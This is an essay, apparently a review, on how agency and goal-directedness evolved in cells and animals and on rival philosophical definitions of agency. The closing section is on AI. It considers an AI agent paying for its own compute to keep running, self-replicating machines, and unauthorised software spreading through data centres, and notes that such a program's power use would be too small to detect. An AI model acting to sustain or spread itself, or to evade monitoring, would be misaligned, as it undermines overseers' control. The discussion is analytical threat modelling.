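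The next steps let animals respond to things at a distance. The lancelet, a small fish-like animal that resembles the ancestors of vertebrates, swims off when a shadow falls on a patch of light-sensitive cells at its front. In the vertebrate lineage, this patch split into two eyes, and a brain region called the tectum began to map where threats were, so a threat on the left made the animal turn right. Part of the tectum later developed connections to the other side of the body, which turned the animal towards things instead of away from them.

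An animal with both circuits faced a new conflict, because an object ahead might be food or a predator. In lampreys, whose ancestors separated from ours about 520 million years ago, small objects activate the approach cells, while large, fast-approaching ones activate escape cells that are harder to trigger. Choosing between two pieces of food requires a different mechanism. Groups of cells that favour different targets inhibit one another, so a group that starts slightly more active inhibits the others more than they inhibit it, and the difference grows until only one group is active.

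The evidence for this part of the history is good. Researchers can make a lamprey turn towards or away from something by stimulating different parts of its tectum. Rodents have two similar circuits, one for things overhead, where predators often come from, and one for things near the ground, where food is. Suryanarayana, Robertson and Grillner (2022), in *The neural bases of vertebrate motor behaviour through the lens of evolution*, regard the lamprey as a guide to the basic plan of the ancestral vertebrate brain, although lampreys have also evolved since. The account of the first nerve nets is much less certain, and Cisek calls the feeding scenario for those animals hypothetical.

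Some behaviour may not fit the scheme either. A Pacific salmon swims upriver, spawns and dies. Spawning could be called negative feedback because it removes the urge to spawn, but it doesn't keep the salmon alive as feeding and escape do. Selection favours survival only as far as it helps an animal leave descendants. Cisek concentrates on finding food and avoiding predators, which usually help with both survival and reproduction, and suggests only that similar mechanisms could apply to finding mates.

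### Why some organisms became more flexible

Cisek describes how control expanded in one lineage but doesn't try to explain why it expanded there and not in others. Three other accounts are more directly relevant to that question.

In *Complexity and the Function of Mind in Nature* (1996), the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith proposed the environmental complexity thesis, that the function of cognition is to help an organism deal with a complex environment. By complexity he meant variety, such as a changing food supply or a patchy habitat. The thesis fits the algae that evolved weaker responses when salinity became less predictable, since variety favours flexibility only if an organism has usable cues. It also fits cases where flexibility has been lost. In *Motility Control of Symbionts and Organelles by the Eukaryotic Cell*, Militello (2019) reports that a bacterium living inside olive flies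 has lost nearly all its genes for movement, apparently because its host provides steady conditions.

The strongest objection to Godfrey-Smith's thesis is that the need for control can come from the organism itself. Fred Keijzer and colleagues argue that the first nervous systems evolved to coordinate contractions across a body many cells wide. An animal that moves by contracting a sheet of muscle has to time the contractions correctly even in uniform water. Organisms also create much of the complexity they face. When some animals began to hunt, they made the environment more complex for their prey. Godfrey-Smith can reply that this still counts as environmental complexity for the prey, but then the environment isn't an independent cause, and he would also have to explain why hunting evolved.

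Mitchell starts from the fact that living things have to take in energy to persist, so food matters to them in a way it can't matter to a rock. Detecting food and moving towards it is therefore worthwhile, and a bacterium that does so is, in his view, acting for reasons that belong to the whole organism and not to its parts. It doesn't have to be aware of these reasons, because evolution has built the right responses into its chemistry. In some later lineages, sensing something no longer led directly to action, which left room for choice.

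The best support for this comes from bacteria such as *Azospirillum*, whose movement depends on whether a place is supplying them with energy. The mutant *E. coli* that swam towards galactose they couldn't digest are harder to explain this way. If such a cell has a reason to swim towards galactose, the reason is that galactose benefited its ancestors. A more general objection is that all life needs to persist, so this need can't explain why some lineages became more flexible than others. Bacteria have persisted for billions of years with the simple kind of control that Mitchell takes as his starting point.

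In *The Evolution of Agency* (2022), the psychologist Michael Tomasello divides the later steps toward humans into four stages. Early vertebrates, for which he uses lizards as a model, pursued goals flexibly. Early mammals could also consider possible actions before choosing one, and early great apes could reflect on their own decisions. Humans added shared goals and norms that they hold each other to. Tomasello links each stage to new kinds of uncertainty, such as competition within social groups.

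Tomasello's best evidence comes from experiments that compare living species. In one, published in 2001, Josep Call and Malinda Carpenter hid food in one of several tubes. Chimpanzees and orangutans that had not seen where it went often bent down to look inside before choosing, and did so less when they had watched the hiding. This suggests that they respond to gaps in their own information. The experiment doesn't show when the ability evolved, since living lizards, squirrels and apes only stand in for extinct ancestors. Octopuses and crows also behave very flexibly, and much of that flexibility evolved separately from ours, so the four stages may describe one route among several. Tomasello's starting point is disputable too. He counts only organisms that make flexible, goal-directed decisions as agents, and the ordered responses of *Stentor* make it harder to draw that line at animals with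 brains.

All three accounts must explain why most lineages stayed simple. Bacteria and archaea live in some of the most changeable places on Earth, and they cope partly through rapid mutation and bet-hedging, which require no elaborate control. Some animals have even become simpler. A sea squirt larva uses a small brain to swim, but once it settles on a rock, it breaks down most of its nervous system and becomes a filter feeder.

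The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould argued that a rise in the maximum complexity of life needs no special explanation. Life began close to the simplest possible form, so lineages had far more room to become complex than to become simpler. If each lineage is equally likely to gain or lose complexity at any step, a few will eventually become very complex while most stay near the minimum. This probably explains why the most flexible organisms are recent and rare. It doesn't explain how any particular ability, such as choosing between approach and escape, spread through a population and lasted. For that to happen, the ability's benefits had to outweigh the burden of the sensors and nerve cells it required. Godfrey-Smith's thesis is the most useful of the three because it suggests when they would.

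### What happened to the goals of single cells

Animals also had to coordinate their own cells, whose ancestors had lived independently. Joining a group often means giving up some control. Militello describes how bacteria swim to a surface to form a biofilm, a colony held together by slime, then switch off their swimming genes until the colony breaks up. Sometimes the partners in a group also divide up the work of behaviour. *Mixotricha*, a single-celled organism from the guts of termites, has four flagella of its own but relies on thousands of bacteria attached to its surface to move. If antibiotics disable the bacteria, it can't move.

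Levin (2019), in *The Computational Boundary of a “Self”*, proposes that cells in a body have pooled their goals, and he defines a goal as the set point of a feedback system. A lone cell regulates conditions inside and immediately around itself. When cells exchange chemical and electrical signals, each can respond to conditions further away, and the group can regulate properties that no single cell has, such as the length of a limb.

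Levin's evidence comes from disturbing developing animals. When researchers moved the eyes and jaws of tadpoles into the wrong places, the parts travelled along unusual paths and stopped once they had formed a largely normal frog's face. A salamander's tail grafted onto the animal's side slowly turned into a limb. Cells can also make random decisions together. If researchers disrupt the process that distinguishes left from right in a frog embryo, each side may become left or right at random, but all the cells on that side develop as the same side.

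These results are good evidence that groups of cells have set points of their own, because the tissue changes its behaviour to correct the disturbance. They are weaker evidence that the set points arose by pooling the goals of cells. Selection on whole animals could have favoured developmental feedback that produced a working face, whatever the cells' ancestors had regulated. Levin's case rests partly on cells having used the same kinds of electrical signals before there were nervous systems. That makes it likely that evolution reused old machinery, but it doesn't show that evolution combined the goals the machinery once served.

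Watson (2023), in *Agency, Goal-Directed Behavior, and Part-Whole Relationships in Biological Systems*, proposes that a system has more agency than its parts if its organisation lets them resolve their conflicts better than they otherwise could, which can mean accepting a short-term loss for a long-term gain. Slime moulds are a difficult test because not all the parts benefit. When food runs out, thousands of amoebae gather, and about a fifth of them die to form a stalk that lifts the rest up as spores. If 100 starving amoebae each had a 10% chance of surviving alone, about 10 would survive. If 20 instead died in the stalk and half of the other 80 reached food, 40 would survive. That is four times as many, but the 20 in the stalk would gain nothing unless we count the survival of their relatives.

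In *Agency in the Evolutionary Transition to Multicellularity*, Newman, Benítez and colleagues conclude that a body's agency depends less strictly on its organisation than a cell's does. A single cell's ability to act depends closely on how its working parts maintain one another, whereas some of a body's new abilities come from the physical behaviour of masses of cells. For example, loosely attached cells can flow like a liquid, and cells that stick together with different strengths can sort themselves into layers. Evolution doesn't have to build such layers step by step, so a group could acquire a new form, and with it new ways to act, fairly abruptly. Development can also divide a cell's abilities among specialised cells, with some concentrating on sensing and others on contracting.

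This conclusion comes from reviewing other people's work and is difficult to test. Newman and colleagues avoid animal embryos because embryonic development has been evolving for more than 600 million years and none of an embryo's cells lives independently. They instead study social bacteria and amoebae, and cancer, in which cells leave groups and form new ones. Researchers can then compare the same kinds of cells alone and together.

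Cancer is also a test of Levin's proposal. If cells in a body share goals because they communicate, a cell that stops communicating should return to its own goals of dividing and spreading. The usual explanation is that cells mutate and selection favours those that multiply faster, as it did with the RNA in Spiegelman's tubes. This explanation does not involve goals, and it accounts well for how tumours evolve drug resistance.

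The two explanations differ most over what should happen when a cancer cell is put back among normal signals. In 1975 Beatrice Mintz and Karl Illmensee injected cells from a mouse tumour called a teratocarcinoma into early mouse embryos. Some embryos grew into healthy mice with normal tissue descended from the tumour cells. In 2013 Brook Chernet and Levin reported that tadpoles given human cancer genes developed fewer tumour-like growths when extra ion channels kept the cells' voltage closer to normal.

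Both experiments show that surrounding signals can restrain cells that would otherwise form tumours. They don't show that the cells rejoined a shared goal, because slowing division or promoting specialisation could have the same effect. Teratocarcinoma cells are also unusually similar to early embryonic cells, and most cancers carry more genetic damage. One of Levin's examples complicates the idea that cancer begins when individual cells break away. When his group caused pigment cells in tadpoles to become like melanoma, chance determined which animals were affected, but within each animal all the pigment cells changed together. The cells were evidently still coordinating as they became cancer-like.

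Cancer therefore probably involves both communication and selection, with lost or altered signals allowing cells to multiply and selection favouring those that multiply fastest. Selection among the cells of a body can favour a tumour even though the tumour kills the body and usually dies with it. A few tumours have outlived the animals in which they began, including one that spreads between dogs during mating. Its cells now live as parasites, thousands of years after the first dog died.

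## Do cells have goals? The dispute from 1943 to 2026

Levin's proposal that the cells of a body pool their goals assumes that cells have goals. In the early twentieth century, many mainstream biologists distrusted talk of purposes, partly because it seemed to put causes after their effects. If a bacterium swims because it is going to reach sugar, a future event appears to cause the swimming.

In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) equated purpose with control by negative feedback, which meant that a future goal did not have to act on the present. A target-seeking torpedo, for example, corrects its course according to the current gap between its heading and the direction of its target. Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, traces the idea to Wiener and Bigelow's war work on a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell reached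 it. The device was not a success, but it led Wiener to think about purpose in terms of feedback.

The three men looked only at an object's inputs and outputs and ignored how it was built. A clock is made for a purpose, but by their standard its movement has none, because its hands are not heading for any final condition. An amoeba following a chemical and a cat chasing a mouse both behave purposefully. The cat also predicts, since it runs towards where the mouse will be.

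They used the idea to explain why some patients with damage to the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, cannot lift a glass of water without their hand swinging more and more widely as it nears the mouth. A machine that overcorrects its errors swings in the same way, so they suggested that the cerebellum keeps the feedback that guides movement under control.

Philosophers, including Taylor in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, soon raised objections. One well-known difficulty is that the goal may not exist. A hungry animal can search a place that contains no food, and absent food can't send signals to correct its path. The definition also treats a thermostat and an animal alike. Rosenblueth and colleagues accepted this because they knew of no kind of behaviour that in principle separated organisms from machines.

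### Teleonomy

In 1958 the biologist Colin Pittendrigh proposed calling goal-directed systems "teleonomic", to recognise their goal-directedness without implying that goals cause things to happen. Other biologists took up the word and changed its meaning, as Dresow and Love (2023) recount in *Teleonomy*. In 1961 Ernst Mayr defined it in terms of programmes. He argued that a bird setting off on migration acts purposefully because natural selection has given it a genetic programme to migrate. Evolution has no such programme, so he held that it has no purpose. According to a passage reproduced in *Foundational issues of network models in biology*, he required a programme to be something material that exists before the process it guides.

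Jacques Monod, who had worked out the lac operon with François Jacob, used the word "teleonomy" more broadly. He described all living things as objects with a project, which was to pass on the information characteristic of their species. Mayr complained that this made teleonomy the same as adaptation.

Mayr's version explains the lac operon, for example, without appealing to the future. *E. coli* has the genes for the repressor and the lactose enzymes before any lactose arrives, and it has them because they helped its ancestors. But Mayr also allowed that a computer can act purposefully when it has suitable instructions, so a programme can serve someone else's goals.

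In the 1970s, philosophers such as Larry Wright made the word "teleonomy" less necessary by pointing out that natural selection already explains traits by what they do. *E. coli* has a serine receptor because earlier copies of the receptor led cells to serine. The effects that explain the receptor all lie in the past, so biologists could say what it is for without embarrassment. Dresow and Love think that "teleonomy" faded partly for this reason and partly because it had come to mean too many things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* reports that biologists and philosophers still question whether such notions are legitimate.

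### Self-production as a source of purpose

In the early 1970s the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela tried to define life without mentioning evolution. They called a system autopoietic, or self-producing, if its processes make the components that keep those processes going and form the system's boundary.

They simulated a simple case with Ricardo Uribe in 1974. A catalyst on a grid joined pairs of particles into links, and the links joined into a chain that could close around the catalyst. Links decayed, but the chain trapped new ones inside, where they could plug the gaps. In 1997 Barry McMullin and Varela found that the published rules had left out one used in the original program, which stopped loose links near the chain from bonding to each other too soon.

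Maturana and Varela insisted that living systems have no purpose, and that purpose exists only in an observer's description. Varela later changed his mind. In a 2002 paper with Andreas Weber, he argued that self-production gives an organism a purpose of its own. They drew on the philosopher Hans Jonas, who had observed that an organism, unlike a stone, exists only as long as it keeps up its metabolism. Some things are therefore good or bad for it, whatever anyone else wants from it.

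Ezequiel Di Paolo pointed out a gap in this argument in 2005. Self-production either continues or stops, so it doesn't explain why a cell that is short of energy but still producing itself should look for food. The cell must also detect that its viability is falling and do something about it.

### Three conditions for an agent

In *Defining Agency* (2009), Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde turned these ideas into a definition with three conditions. An agent must set itself apart from its surroundings, be an active source of its interactions with them, and regulate this activity according to its own norms.

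They tested the conditions on cases most people would agree about. Gas in a jar fails the first, because the jar holds it together. A cell that takes in water by osmosis meets the first but not the second, since the water would flow anyway. A kitten warmed by its mother benefits but is not an agent, because the mother does the work. The tremors of someone with Parkinson's disease come from the person's own body but follow no norm, so they fail the third. A bacterium that steers by its metabolism meets all three.

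The second condition is the hardest to state. An agent can't simply be whatever supplies the energy, because a gliding bird lets the wind do most of the work. The team therefore looked for an asymmetry in who changes the terms of the interaction. If *S* is the state of the system and *E* that of its environment, then

d*S*/d*t* = *F*(*S*, *E*)

d*E*/d*t* = *G*(*S*, *E*)

Each affects the other, so these equations don't pick out an agent. But both also depend on background conditions, and an agent can change some of them, here called *p*:

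Δ*p* = *H*(*S*)

After a diver jumps off a cliff, gravity controls the movement, much as it would if the diver had slipped. The dive is still an action because the diver brought about the change from standing on solid ground to free fall.

In the full definition, an agent is a network of interdependent processes that would run down if separated. It changes how it interacts with its environment in ways that help maintain some of those processes. The network doesn't have to be a metabolism. Barandiaran and colleagues allow that patterns of brain activity or social habits could also sustain themselves, and so might form agents. Barandiaran (2025), in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, extends the account from protocells to human autonomy.

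The definition applies to one kind of interaction at a time, which is useful when classifying the behaviour of *E. coli*. A normal cell that swims towards serine qualifies, because it can eat the serine. Adler's mutants do not qualify when they swim towards galactose, which they can't digest, although their receptors and motors work in the same way.

Reproduction is a more awkward case for a definition of agency based on self-maintenance. Male antechinuses, small Australian marsupials, mate so frantically in the breeding season that they suffer internal bleeding and liver damage and die soon afterwards. Males that researchers kept away from females lived longer. The definition seems to imply that the males are not agents while they mate, which is hard to accept.

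### Moreno's requirement

The philosopher Álvaro Moreno also starts from self-maintenance but draws a sharper line between what happens inside a cell and how it deals with its surroundings. A cell's constitutive processes build and repair it. Some of these are also interactive, meaning that their specific function is to manage the cell's exchanges with its environment, and Moreno holds that agency requires processes of this kind. A simple example is a pump that moves ions out of the cell against their natural flow, because it uses the cell's energy and protects the conditions on which the cell depends. Mossio, who has developed the theory with Moreno, describes the requirement as behaviour that the organism's own organisation makes possible and that helps maintain that organisation.

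Rosslenbroich, Kümmell and Bembé (2024) reject this restriction in *Agency as an Inherent Property of Living Organisms*. When a cell's membrane stiffens, the cell adds more unsaturated fatty acids, which keep the membrane fluid. Rosslenbroich and colleagues count this as agency, whereas Moreno would call it internal regulation. The 2024 paper's definition makes every living cell an agent, so it can't help explain how some early systems became agents and others did not.

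Bich, Moreno and colleagues also require a dedicated second-order control for regulation. This conflicts with a less noticed part of the 2009 definition, in which Barandiaran and colleagues hold that the adjustment must come from the system as a whole. They regard a part that follows a fixed norm regardless of the system's state as an outside constraint on the system. The steering system of *E. coli* returns its signalling activity to much the same set point whether or not the cell is starving. A strict reading of the 2009 definition would therefore favour *Azospirillum*, which steers mostly by its energy supply. The requirement for second-order control fits *E. coli* better, but it excludes chemical systems that move without a separate regulator.

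In *On Minimal Autonomous Agency*, Moreno distinguishes the simplest agent we know of from the simplest that could exist, and argues that even someone trying to build the second needs to study how living things produced the first.

### Goals set from outside

In *Agency as Internal Control*, Babcock and McShea distinguish having a goal from being an agent. They call a system goal-directed if it returns to its path after a disturbance and can find that path from different starting points. In their view, a larger structure around the system, which they call a field, always guides it.

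Their main example is a dung beetle rolling its ball away from a dung pile, where other beetles might steal it. The beetle uses the pattern of polarised light in the sky to keep to a straight line over stones and through grass. When researchers blocked beetles' upward view with small shields, the beetles could no longer find their way. The beetle needs its brain and legs to move in a straight line, but only the sky provides the direction. By the same reasoning, Babcock and McShea count a rock falling down a well as very slightly goal-directed, with gravity as its field.

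Agency, on this account, is the part of this guidance that happens inside the thing being guided. A swimmer who heads out to sea to escape noisy children is acting as an agent, but one carried out by a current is not. The first swimmer's desire for quiet is, on this account, a large-scale pattern of brain activity that directs the smaller circuits that move the arms. More layers of internal direction allow more agency, so a beetle has more than a bacterium. A hurricane has a little, because its rotation shapes the eye at its centre.

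Babcock and McShea say that, under the theory, *E. coli* has more agency in uniform water than in a gradient of food because nothing outside the cell directs it in uniform water, though they accept that it will starve there.

This doesn't fit well with their own account of control. They say that one thing controls another if changes in the first reliably show up in the second, and that someone who throws dice causes the result but does not control it. In uniform water, each tumble points *E. coli* in a largely random direction. The cell influences when it turns, but it has no more control over where it ends up than the thrower has over how the dice land.

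Babcock and McShea's emphasis on the surroundings is still a useful correction, because a cell can't find sugar without information from outside itself. But the field doesn't determine what counts as a goal. *E. coli* follows a gradient of serine but not an equally directional gradient of glycerol, because of its receptors. Babcock and McShea concede that their theory can't predict whether a particular thing will respond to a field.

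### The case against biological agency

*Biological agency* (DiFrisco and Gawne, 2025) argues against a stronger claim, that organisms have a capacity to pursue goals and determine their own activity which neither mechanisms nor natural selection can explain. It argues that such a capacity would add nothing to those explanations. Mechanisms explain how a wound heals, and selection explains why the mechanisms favour healing. Adding that the body has the goal of healing predicts nothing further and doesn't help explain why some wounds fail to heal.

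They also argue that behaviour alone can't reveal a system's goal. Animals tend towards death from many starting points and despite many disturbances, but death isn't their goal. The antechinus's behaviour looks self-destructive if its offspring are ignored. Some insects lay eggs on car bonnets, apparently mistaking the shiny surface for water. Selection explains both what the insects were looking for and why they now fail to find it.

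The claim that an organism acts "as a whole" is hard to test. An experimenter can change a cell's temperature, remove a protein or block a receptor, but can't change the whole cell while leaving its parts alone. Any experiment will therefore show the effects of particular parts or properties. DiFrisco and Gawne describe the lac operon as a system with two stable states that can switch between them when conditions change. They say that if this switch is a choice, then a heated liquid also makes a choice when its convection pattern changes.

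They reject the idea that human agency must have existed in a weaker form in bacteria. Birds evolved from wingless dinosaurs, but saying that those dinosaurs could fly a little would not explain flight. In their view, people see agency in simple organisms partly because they see it almost everywhere. In a 1944 experiment, Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a film of moving triangles and a circle, and most viewers described the shapes as chasing or helping one another.

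### Ball's reply

Ball, in *A response to 'Biological agency'*, accepts that some writers have claimed too much. But he thinks DiFrisco and Gawne mistake agency for a rival explanation when it is the name of a phenomenon. Light absorption and electron movement explain photosynthesis, and nobody concludes that photosynthesis isn't real. Similarly, evolved mechanisms could explain agency without showing that it isn't real.

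He adds that natural selection leaves most questions about behaviour unanswered. It explains why hares flee from foxes, but not why a particular hare turns left, which depends on the ground, how tired the hare is and how close the fox is. A theory of agency would describe how organisms combine such information and settle conflicts between goals. He argues that viewers of the 1944 film were right to detect purposes behind the movements, because Heider and Simmel had designed them to tell a story, but wrong to attribute those purposes to the shapes themselves.

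One of Ball's examples is confusing. He says a "phage" uses feedback between sensing and movement to pursue bacteria, and consumes them. This describes a white blood cell. The viruses that biologists usually call phages cannot propel themselves and drift until they bump into a bacterium.

### Where they disagree

Despite the tone of their exchange, Ball and his opponents both think that evolution gave organisms their goal-directed behaviour and that ordinary mechanisms carry it out. They disagree about whether "agency" is a useful name for what the fox, the white blood cell and the bacterium have in common.

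So far the sceptics have the stronger case. Photosynthesis is a definite set of reactions whose rates biologists can measure, but there is no agreed measure of agency. In Quanta Magazine's *Is Life Just Different?* (2026), Ball concedes that a proper theory of agency doesn't yet exist. The philosopher Samir Okasha told him that "agency" often seems to be only a grander name for an organism's ability to respond in different ways. Moss's *Concepts of Agency* (2024) reports that the first concept on Okasha's own list is so weak that it requires only an internal source of action.

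Ball's hope for general principles isn't unreasonable, though. Yi and colleagues argued that reliable perfect adaptation requires integral feedback. Their argument applies to both bacteria and machines, and a theory of agency would need results like this. But they reached it using the ordinary language of control engineering.

DiFrisco and Gawne disagree more deeply with those who base goals on self-maintenance. If a chemist assembled a working copy of *E. coli* from simple chemicals, the cell would swim to serine, eat it and repair itself, but it would have no ancestors. It would have no goals if goals come from past selection, but it would have the same goals as any other *E. coli* if they come from its present organisation.

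The same question arises about the first protocell in which a useful feedback appeared by chance. On the selection view, that protocell had no goal, but its descendants did once selection had favoured the feedback, even though their chemistry might have been identical. It seems better to judge what a system is doing now by its present organisation, and to use selection to explain why such systems are common. The antechinus shows the limit of this approach, because its mating makes sense only if we consider the offspring it leaves.

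DiFrisco and Gawne largely exempt the self-maintenance accounts from their criticism. They say these accounts define agency by cellular processes that biologists can explain without the word "agency". That is true, but it doesn't settle whether the chemist's cell would have goals.

### Separating agency from autonomy

López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, try to reduce the confusion by naming four separate conditions. A system is autonomous if it regenerates the parts and constraints that keep it going while matter and energy pass through it. It is goal-directed if its activity favours its own viability. It has agency if it also adjusts how it interacts with the environment in anticipation of what may happen. It is open-ended if it can restructure what it senses, how it acts and even the norms by which it succeeds or fails.

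They order their models by which relations each one retains, and some models can't be ranked against each other. They don't present the four as successive stages of evolution. They also criticise Barandiaran and colleagues for an approach so permissive that flames and thermostats might qualify as agents. That criticism seems unfair, because the 2009 conditions exclude anything whose norms come from a user.

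If agency requires anticipation, fewer organisms have it, though perhaps not many fewer. In the gut, *E. coli* tends to meet lactose before maltose, another sugar. Amir Mitchell and colleagues reported in 2009 that lactose partly switches on the cell's genes for using maltose. When they grew the bacteria for about 500 generations with lactose but no maltose afterwards, this early response weakened or disappeared. The response prepares a cell for maltose it is likely to meet, but the cell inherits the link between the two sugars rather than learning it.

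### Five systems under the rival criteria

Most entries in the table apply a definition to a case its authors did not discuss, so some are open to argument. DiFrisco and Gawne would not call any of the five an agent, and their row covers only goals.

| Criterion | Flame | Thermostat | Moving droplet | Virus | *E. coli* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative feedback guides its behaviour (Rosenblueth and colleagues) | No | Yes | Yes, in a gradient | No | Yes |
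| It follows a programme (Mayr) | No | Perhaps, its maker's | No | Yes, inside a host | Yes |
| It has its own boundary, activity and norms (Barandiaran and colleagues) | No | No | Doubtful | No | Yes |
| It maintains itself by regulating its interactions (Moreno) | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Larger structures inside it direct smaller ones (Babcock and McShea) | Slightly | Slightly | Slightly | Slightly | More so |
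| Past selection gave it goals (DiFrisco and Gawne) | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| It produces itself and anticipates (López-Díaz and Gershenson) | No | No | No | No | Probably |

A candle flame keeps itself going because its heat melts and vaporises more wax and draws in fresh air. But no part of it changes what it does when the wax runs low. The droplet is a harder case, because its reaction and movement sustain each other but don't rebuild the droplet.

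Viruses are the clearest case in which the criteria conflict. Selection has shaped them as thoroughly as it has bacteria, yet a virus particle has no metabolism and can't repair itself. Inside a host, a virus may do more. The virus lambda has a genetic switch that either keeps it dormant in the bacterium's DNA or makes new particles and bursts the cell, depending partly on the state of the host. Patrick Forterre has argued that we should therefore regard the infected cell, not the particle, as the living form of a virus. Even on that view, bursting the cell spreads the virus's genes by destroying the system that did the regulating.

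### Agency, experience and moral status

Most people who attribute agency to bacteria don't think that bacteria feel anything. Ball quotes an essay in which Levin and the philosopher Daniel Dennett say that agents, as they use the word, need not be conscious or have minds. Sonia Sultan, a biologist who argues that organisms have agency, told Quanta Magazine that this agency involves neither conscious desire nor intention.

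Peter Godfrey-Smith, who proposed the environmental complexity thesis, sees a closer connection. In his 2016 paper *Mind, Matter, and Metabolism* and his later books, he treats the activity of simple living things as an early stage in the history of experience. In his view, an organism that keeps itself going and acts on what it senses has something like a point of view, because events matter to it. Animals that move about also have to distinguish the changes they cause from other changes. When an animal turns its head, for instance, the whole scene shifts, and the animal has to tell this apart from something moving towards it. Godfrey-Smith thinks that experience grew gradually out of such abilities, mainly in animals with nervous systems, and he doesn't claim that bacteria have it.

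The psychologist Arthur Reber goes much further and holds that every cell is sentient, or able to feel. He therefore does not have to say when feeling began, but he needs evidence that cells feel, and their behaviour provides little. *E. coli* relies on phosphate and methyl groups to steer, and an electronic circuit could reproduce the same feedback. We can say that food benefits the cell without supposing that the cell enjoys reaching it.

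Researchers who look for feeling in animals usually want more evidence than a useful response. In 2009 Robert Elwood and Mirjam Appel gave hermit crabs small electric shocks inside their shells. The crabs more readily left a kind of shell they disliked than one they preferred, so they seemed to weigh the shock against the value of the shell. This makes pain more plausible in crabs, but a trade-off doesn't establish feeling by itself. Nobody thinks the simulated disc that needed two foods felt hungry, but it also gave more weight to whichever one it was short of.

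Godfrey-Smith's gradual account is therefore more plausible than Reber's, because it connects experience with abilities that only some organisms have. But it doesn't show that agency leads to experience. Plants and bacteria have regulated themselves for a very long time without, as far as we know, developing feelings. At most, agency may have been one requirement for experience.

Philosophers disagree about whether a being must be able to feel to have moral status. Peter Singer argues that only a being that can suffer or enjoy things has interests for us to consider. On his view, agency in bacteria makes no moral difference unless they are also sentient. Paul Taylor, in *Respect for Nature* (1986), held that every organism pursues its own good and deserves respect for that reason, whether or not it feels anything.

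Taylor's view would make the definition of agency a moral question, because a self-regulating protocell might have a claim on us. The view's weak point is the inference that if something has a good of its own, we have a reason to promote it. An antibiotic is bad for the bacteria it kills, and some of these bacteria can swim away from harmful chemicals. Few people think this gives a doctor even a slight reason to withhold the drug.

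## Arguments from early life about goals in artificial systems

According to the self-maintenance accounts, a bacterium swimming towards food has a goal of its own, while a thermostat has only its user's. Writers on artificial intelligence have used early life to argue both that machines can't have goals of their own and that some machines soon could.

Arguments from early life about goals in machines involve different processes. A machine might have to maintain itself, as a cell does. Some designs might leave more copies than others, as some RNAs did in Spiegelman's tubes. Or training might build machinery for pursuing goals into a program because programs with such machinery score better, much as selection built the steering system of *E. coli*. Any of these could happen without the others. A company can train a program to pursue a goal even if the program doesn't have to maintain itself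 and leaves no copies. Machines that don't maintain themselves could therefore still have goals that come from selection or training.

### Machines with no upkeep to do

Soto and Sonnenschein (2025), in *Could Machines Develop Autonomous Agency?*, argue that even the simplest agency requires a living cell. Organisms must continually make their own components, whereas a computer's hardware is made in a factory. They also ask who would judge whether a machine's action had succeeded. If only the engineer can judge this, the goal seems to belong to the engineer.

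Another proposed condition for agency is ancestry. Every organism alive today comes from an earlier organism, whereas a flame can start without an earlier flame. But ancestry can't be a requirement if agency ever began, because the first organism had no parent.

Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, puts more weight on energy. Unlike a bacterium, a program uses no energy to keep itself in existence. A user can store, delete and reload it, and it will run as before. Its goals also come from outside, even when programmers convey them indirectly through training data. Jaeger accepts that a program can simulate self-production but thinks the simulation is extremely unlikely to be alive. To escape these limits, a program would have to generate its own hardware to suit its own goals.

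This describes a program in storage well, but a running program's viability can depend on what it does. Suppose an AI agent, a program that takes many actions without step-by-step instructions, rents a computer for $10 a day and stops when its money runs out. If it has $30 saved and earns $9 a day, it will last a month. If it finds work that pays $12 a day, it can carry on indefinitely. Even so, it resembles the thermostat whose battery fails in the cold, because the computer stays intact after the agent stops, and anyone with a copy of the program could restart it. Jaeger therefore seems right that present programs aren't precarious in the way a bacterium is.

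### Whether machines without their own goals can be dangerous

Jaeger concludes that AI is extremely unlikely to run free of human control, and that we should worry about harmful uses of narrower programs. Soto and Sonnenschein likewise attribute any harm to the people who design and use the machines. Both conclusions require the further premise that a machine without goals of its own won't pursue an outcome nobody wants.

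The German torpedoes of the Second World War that steered towards the sound of a ship's propellers are a counterexample. Such a torpedo had no goal of its own, because hitting the target mattered only to the people who fired it. But U-boat crews had orders to dive and keep quiet after firing one, in case it homed in on their own boat. The torpedo followed noise as a proxy for an enemy ship. The noise usually did come from one, but the torpedo corrected its course just as well when it came from somewhere else.

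Soto and Sonnenschein may still be right that people deserve the blame for what their machines do. But people can be to blame for a machine's actions without being able to control it, just as someone who is to blame for a forest fire may be unable to put it out.

Jaeger also argues that a program without agency can't be generally intelligent. This follows partly from Jaeger's definition of general intelligence, which includes setting one's own goals. A program that can't do this could still plan very well towards goals that people give it. Jaeger also expected programs to do badly at loosely defined problems, but this looks less convincing now that AI agents can turn brief instructions into long pieces of working software.

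Where a goal comes from matters for some predictions. A torpedo that runs out of fuel sinks, and nothing in its design makes it look for more. A hungry bacterium searches for food whether or not the bacterium is useful to anyone. If machines had needs of their own, we would expect them to gather resources even when nobody had given them a task.

### Machines that gather energy and reproduce

*Modelling the Threat from AI* (Hossaini, 2025) starts from a similar view of agency but reaches a less reassuring conclusion. On this account, an agent captures energy, uses it to maintain itself and reproduces. Present machines don't do this, but bacteria do it with almost no intelligence, so a machine might become an agent long before it was more intelligent than people. Hossaini describes a crude robot from 1998 whose small neural network learned to avoid obstacles and identify objects. If such a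 robot could also make its own replacements, it could spread like zebra mussels, which have invaded lakes and rivers far from their native range.

Hossaini is right that harm doesn't require intelligence, but understates how hard self-reproduction is. A bacterium builds its parts from small molecules in the water around it. A robot needs motors, batteries and computer chips, and chips come from some of the most complex factories in the world. Software can reproduce much more easily because it only has to copy itself onto existing computers. In this way it resembles a virus, which relies on the machinery of a host cell.

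This difference affects Hossaini's proposals. One is to restrict machines that draw energy directly from their environment. That rule would cover a harmless solar-powered garden lamp but not a program that spreads through data centres on electricity that other people pay for. Another is to look for unexplained patterns in the energy that computer networks use. But an unauthorised program occupying 100 servers, at one kilowatt each, would account for only 0.1% of the power used by a 100-megawatt data centre. Ordinary changes in demand could easily hide that amount.

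### What reinforcement learning takes for granted

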